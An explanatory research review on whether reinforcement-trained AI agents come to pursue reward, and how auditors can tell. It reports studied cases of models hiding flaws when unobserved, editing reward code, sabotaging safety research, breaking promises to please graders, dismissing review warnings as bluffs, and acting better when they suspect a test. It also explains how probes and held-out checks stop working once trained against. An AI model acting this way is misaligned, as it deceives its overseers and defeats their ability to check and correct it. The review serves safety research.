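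Suppose the apricot agent sometimes bruises the fruit. If it reports the bruise, it earns 0.5. If it turns the bruise face down, it earns 1 when the person doesn't look underneath and 0 when they do. The person looks 80% of the time, and the agent can tell when they will. Its average reward in these episodes is

$$\text{always report: } 0.5,\qquad \text{always hide: } 0.2,\qquad \text{hide only when safe: } 0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5=0.6.$$

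The penalties discourage the agent from always hiding bruises. But the policy "report bruises unless nobody will look" still gets more reward than honesty, and Byrnes expects the agent's motives to end up matching that policy.

An agent caught by a trap may learn only what traps look like, as with the false notices in the apricot room. It may not come to dislike deception. Byrnes compares such an agent to a prisoner punished for several failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards gone, the prisoner won't stay in the cell out of a new dislike of freedom. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone learns something about that scone and keeps liking good ones.

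Byrnes also doesn't expect simplicity to favour "follow the rules" over "follow the rules except when you can get away with breaking them". Game-playing programs can already learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghosts turn blue. He treats a preference for simple rules as a tie-breaker, which no longer applies once the agent has got away with breaking a rule, because the version with the exception then fits its experience better.

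Byrnes acknowledges that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because training often fails to find the policy with the most reward. He is mainly concerned with future agents that plan and learn much as brains do. He applies the argument to language models only if their abilities come to depend overwhelmingly on reward training, and he thinks the good behaviour they absorb from human text fades as developers do more of this training.

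He proposes making the reward depend partly on what happens inside the agent. The reward-signal goal fits every environment only if reward depends solely on what the agent does, and this change would break that assumption. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he models the idea on human social instincts. People feel a little pride when they imagine a friend approving of them, so behaving well can be rewarding even when nobody sees it.

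He explains the mechanism with a spider. Believing that a spider is nearby is unpleasant, as well as seeing one, because the brain system that produces the penalty has generalised from the sight to the thought. If the penalty depended only on seeing the spider, a person would soon learn to shut their eyes. An agent whose penalties generalised in this way might find it unpleasant to hide a bruise even when nobody was going to look.

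Nobody yet knows how to write such a reward function for an artificial agent, and not every reward based on internal states would help. Byrnes notes, for example, that rewarding curiosity makes alignment harder. A program that reads an agent's thoughts would also need to be hard to fool, since training would strengthen any way of thinking that the program wrongly scored as honest.

Byrnes also considers stopping some of the updates early. Continued training fits an agent's desires more closely to the reward, including its errors, so developers might try to preserve a desire for apricots that formed before the agent understood the button. But if the desires stop changing too soon, the agent may be left with a crude one, such as wanting any orange fruit on any plate. He thinks halting all such updates after a fixed time is too blunt, and he has no elegant solution to the trade-off.

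## How can one tell which goal a trained model has learned?

If the apricot agent puts a wax apricot on the plate when the person won't notice, it has exploited a faulty reward, but reward isn't necessarily its goal. Past updates may have left it with a habit of reaching for wax apricots. Or it may have a further goal, such as staying in use for years, and expect high reward to help.

Suppose these three motives and the outcome goal are equally likely at first. An agent with the outcome goal uses wax by mistake in 1% of such episodes, and an agent with any of the other motives uses it in 90%. If the agent uses a wax apricot in one episode, the probability of the outcome goal falls from 25% to about 0.4%, while the other three motives remain equally likely, at about 33% each.

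The same problem arises with current models, because a high rate of cheating doesn't show why a model cheats. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

To separate the motives, one needs situations in which they lead to different actions:

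| Motive | Wax would fool the person | The agent gets a believable offer to set its own reward | The agent believes the grader rewards peaches, but the designers still want apricots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal | delivers a real apricot | declines | delivers a real apricot |
| Habit of using wax | uses wax | ignores the offer | uses wax |
| Reward-signal goal | uses wax | accepts | delivers a peach |
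| Ulterior goal | uses wax | declines, in case accepting gets it replaced | delivers a peach |

No two rows are the same, so together these situations would identify an agent's motive if it had only one and never suspected a test. But real models may have several motives, and they often suspect that they are being tested.

### Offering a model its own reward

Redwood Research describes a test in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should do so even if it expects the developers to discard it afterwards.

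The model may be hard to convince that the offer is real. Suppose the apricot agent expects 0.9 from ordinary work. Accepting the offer gets it 1 if the offer is real and 0 if the developers step in, so it should accept only if it is more than 90% sure that they will keep their word. If the register can hold 100, it needs to be only more than 0.9% sure, so developers can partly make up for distrust by offering more. Redwood Research also suggests that developers build a reputation for honesty or train the model to believe them, but warns that both may fail.

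Accepting the offer is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. Declining it is weaker evidence that all is well, because a model whose main goal is to stay in use would also decline.

Training against the result ruins the test. If the agent accepts the offer and the developers respond with a low reward, they break the promise the test depends on. The agent can correctly conclude that accepting such offers doesn't bring high reward, and it will decline the next one even if it wants reward as much as before.

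### Measurements kept out of training

Developers can also keep a good measurement out of training and use it only to check the model. In the apricot room, a chemist might test the fruit without telling the agent or the training program the result. If the person approves 950 of 1,000 plates and the chemist finds wax on 150 of the approved plates, the agent has been exploiting the person's mistakes. Redwood Research points out that such a result is evidence of misalignment but doesn't show that the agent is a reward-seeker.

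If the trainers start basing the reward on the chemist's results, the wax will probably disappear, but the agent may just have switched to satisfying the chemist. If a better imitation fools the chemist too, the trainers will have no independent measurement left to reveal it.

A test can lose its value even if its result never reaches the register. Suppose a developer's training method always produces reward-seekers, and a test catches 90% of them. If the developer retrains from scratch until a model passes, this takes ten attempts on average, and the model that passes is still a reward-seeker. According to Redwood Research, a company in a race must then deploy a visibly misaligned model, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind.

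Companies can at least keep their tests separate from training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that, except where marked, the company's alignment tests don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training. This prevents the model from memorising the tests, but it may still recognise that it is being tested.

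### Looking inside the model

Auditors can examine how a model reaches a decision as well as what it does. The simplest method is to read the reasoning many models write before they act. Auditors can also examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates from these numbers whether a concept, such as "someone will grade this", is active. In *steering*, auditors strengthen or weaken the activation pattern for a concept and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A probe can detect that the model represents its grader, but auditors need an intervention such as steering to test whether that representation affects its behaviour.

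These methods also stop working once developers train against them, because training then favours any thoughts about the grader that the methods miss. OpenAI's researchers give the same warning about training against a model's written reasoning. They therefore use the reasoning that models still write openly to check whether new detection methods work.

### Experiments before 2026

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious flaws in their rewards. Early tasks rewarded flattery, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist. They then gave the model a task in which it could edit the program that computed its reward, and it did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts (0.14%). A comparison model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts, so learning to exploit small flaws made direct interference more likely.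 But a competent agent with a firm goal over the reward signal would have edited the program nearly every time.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, gave a model a known motive and asked auditors to find it. They trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit most of these errors. The model also exploited some errors it had only read about, which would be unexpected if it had only learned a separate habit for each error. Three of the four auditing teams worked out the motive. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Auditors can therefore find a planted motive, but they may have a harder time when no documents in the training data describe it.

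In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as much but misbehaved far less in other ways. Two models can therefore exploit the same reward equally often but behave very differently elsewhere.

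### What o3 wrote about its graders

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3's reasoning about grading grew during a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training. The researchers call such reasoning "metagaming" when it concerns rewards or oversight outside the story of the task. On alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model recognised that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in general rose on both alignment and engineering tests. On one test, it rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

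Safety training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of transcripts, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large drop in the first test could mean that the model now behaves well for the intended reasons, or that it still thinks about graders without writing it down. OpenAI's researchers were still trying to determine which explanation was right when they published the results.

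A small follow-up, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, gave o3 an instruction and a hint that a different answer would earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model. It sometimes did so even when warned that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

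In the discussion of the experiment, one reader compared it to an honest test that the model had failed. The reader argued that a model with an ulterior goal would have avoided such an obvious trap, so o3 was probably close to a pure reward-seeker. Another participant, apparently the author, replied that training had not yet rewarded the model for looking aligned, so a model with an ulterior goal had little reason to hide it, and that such minor misbehaviour doesn't usually delay a release. The participant concluded of o3's motive that "we can't tell what it is", which seems right. An honest test separates these motives only if the model expects to lose something later by accepting.

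### Reversing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about a grader, an experiment that matches the last column of the table. To create these beliefs, they wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and another authority wants the opposite. They trained one copy on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences, so the copies couldn't learn the behaviour by imitation.

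The trials need a second authority because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. In trials with only one authority, the researchers found such effects and couldn't identify whom a model was trying to please. Giving the grader and the users conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

Let $R_1$ be how often a model does something when it believes that the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't. Let $R_2$ be how often it does the same thing when it believes the reverse. The measure is

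$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader, and a negative value means that it follows the other authority. A habit that depends on neither gives a value near zero. The logarithms compensate for how little further a rate can move when it is already close to 0% or 100%.

The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained, each to please a different authority: a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

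They then tested four checkpoints of o3 on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over training, the model increasingly followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to any authority they read about. The average over 14 tests rose clearly, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

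In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise and the $\Delta$ calculated from those rates.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | $\Delta$ |
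|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model that followed the leadership would have had the higher rate in the second column of percentages. Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference in the test that tempts the model to falsify a log.

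This is better evidence than a count of exploits because it can distinguish a general interest in the grader from a narrow habit of using particular exploits. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with exploitable rewards. On one choice of style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so a habit of using those exploits wouldn't explain why the models also followed the grader's preferred programming style.

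The method doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. It also gives little evidence about whether a model would seize the register if it could. The late checkpoint broke a promise in order to satisfy the grader, but it didn't tamper with the grader in that test.

The evidence about o3 is also limited, since it comes from a single training run, before safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways. If a new model shows no shift, its goals may not involve the grader, or it may not have recalled the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues also worry that more capable models will detect that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their preferences.

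### Thoughts about graders in Claude

Models may think about graders without mentioning them. Anthropic examined this in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, using a tool that translates a network's activations into sentences. It applied the tool to 50 random points in each programming transcript from training, using a somewhat different version of the model from the one released. In some types of task, the model often represented a grader that its text didn't mention. Usually it only passively believed that someone would grade the work, but sometimes it was considering how to please the grader.

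The tool can produce false results, so the researchers compared its results with those from probes, and the two broadly agreed. Both kinds of awareness became more common during training, mainly in tasks where another model graded the work and seemed easiest to exploit.

They then weakened the pattern for grader awareness. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it was following instructions, and its reward for these aspects of its behaviour fell. So grader awareness had been changing the model's behaviour in ways that earned reward. But the effects were mostly on presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

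This doesn't show that Mythos 5 wants reward. A habit of writing in a certain style whenever a grader seems likely would produce the same result. The researchers found little awareness of graders in transcripts from the model's use inside the company, so the style may partly disappear when nobody is grading. But when they made training prompts look more like real use, the style became less common while the awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts matter too. Anthropic also describes an experiment it didn't run, which would strengthen the awareness and check whether the model cheats more.

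The September card for Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model openly mentioned a grader that the prompt had not. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model already did this in most of its long programming transcripts, and the rate barely changed afterwards. So the increase seen in o3 does not occur in every model, and this stage of training did not create the tendency in Mythos 5.1. In training tasks about alignment and general good conduct, the rate was about 5% by the end.

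How often a model talks about graders may also differ from how often it cheats successfully. On a large group of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier Claude models. It tried to get answers or hidden tests far more often, in roughly a fifth of episodes on one set of tasks. The low rate of rewarded cheating is encouraging because it means training rarely reinforced cheating, but it is weak evidence about why the model made the attempts.

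Another finding in the same card could reflect either a habit or a goal. Some of the training tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords. Anthropic built new tasks without this flaw, and every Claude model it tested tried to guess passwords in all of them. A model whose goal is reward might do this, as might a model with a broad habit of getting past login screens. The test doesn't separate these explanations because it didn't vary what the model believed about its grader.

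### When the model recognises the test

All these methods become less informative if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments, but it treats this rate as a lower bound on how often models suspect a test, because they may do so without saying it.

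*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, November 2026) describes a test in which models attempted a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without a sentence explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of attempts, but cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

Whether Fable 5.2 cheats evidently depends on context. But it might be seeking the testers' approval, trying to avoid retraining, or simply reading the sentence as a request to behave well. The experiment used one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most tasks in a wider benchmark, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good results on obvious traps may not carry over to ordinary work.

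Audits of internals show the same trend. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 gave Anthropic's investigators signs that awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

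Researchers can try to weaken a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 in 200 test scenarios, using three patterns. One clearly reduced the model's talk of being tested and increased its misaligned behaviour. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects, and some unrelated patterns changed misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount. The experiment suggests that awareness of tests improves behaviour somewhat, but it can't measure the effect precisely.

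### Two mechanisms behind one prediction

So far, audits have relied on the network processing a real apricot and a faked reading differently somewhere inside. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether an efficient method can always find such a difference. It considers an AI that predicts what its sensors will show and chooses actions with good predicted readings. The AI might predict a good reading because an apricot will be on the plate or because someone will have tampered with the camera, which are two different mechanisms behind the same prediction. If inspectors could always tell which mechanism was at work, they could reject plans that rely on tampering, even of a kind they had never seen.

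ARC's best example of how this might fail comes from testing whether a number is prime. Fermat's test for a number $n$ picks a random smaller number $a$ and checks whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. With $n=7$ and $a=3$, for instance, $3^7$ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3. Most other numbers fail for some $a$. With $n=15$ and $a=2$, the remainder is 8 instead of 2.

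Some numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561=3\times 11\times 17$, which passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all happen to divide 560. A prime passes because it has no smaller prime factors. The test result is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show why a number passed.

In the analogy, a prime stands for a real apricot, a Carmichael number for a tampered camera, and passing the test for a good predicted reading. Carmichael numbers are rare, so a random search would seldom find one. But a search for a number that passes and also has a property rare among primes may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for an easy way to get a good reading may find a plan that tampers with the camera if real apricots are hard to get.

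For primes, the Rabin–Miller test can detect composite numbers that pass Fermat's test, by checking intermediate steps of a similar calculation. With $n=561$ and $a=2$, $2^{140}$ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and $67^2$ leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1, so 561 is not prime. But knowing Fermat's test doesn't automatically lead to this better one, which mathematicians found only in the 1970s. Similarly, training might produce a network that predicts readings well, while nobody knows how to find the calculation that separates real outcomes from tampering.

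If no efficient calculation could distinguish a plan to deliver an apricot from a plan to fake one, the problem would extend beyond audits. Rewarding the AI for honest answers about tampering wouldn't solve it, because training couldn't find a way to produce those answers, and studying the network wouldn't help either. In a sense the AI wouldn't know which of the two it was planning, so it could hardly have a goal about one and not the other.

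ARC considers three alternatives in case the mechanisms can't always be separated:

- Developers could make sensors so secure that tampering is harder than the task. ARC finds it frightening to depend on this if the most capable AIs are all inclined to tamper.
- They could make tampering impossible by accident, then look for signs that the AI is deliberately attempting it. It isn't clear that those signs would always be detectable.
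- They could define what it means for an AI to know that it is tampering, and check that any AI they use understands its situation well enough to know.

ARC's undated essay gives a probability of about 20% that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It offers no proof and no counterexample, and even the primes don't provide one, because better primality tests exist. Part of the difficulty is that nobody had yet defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to state the claim as a theorem.
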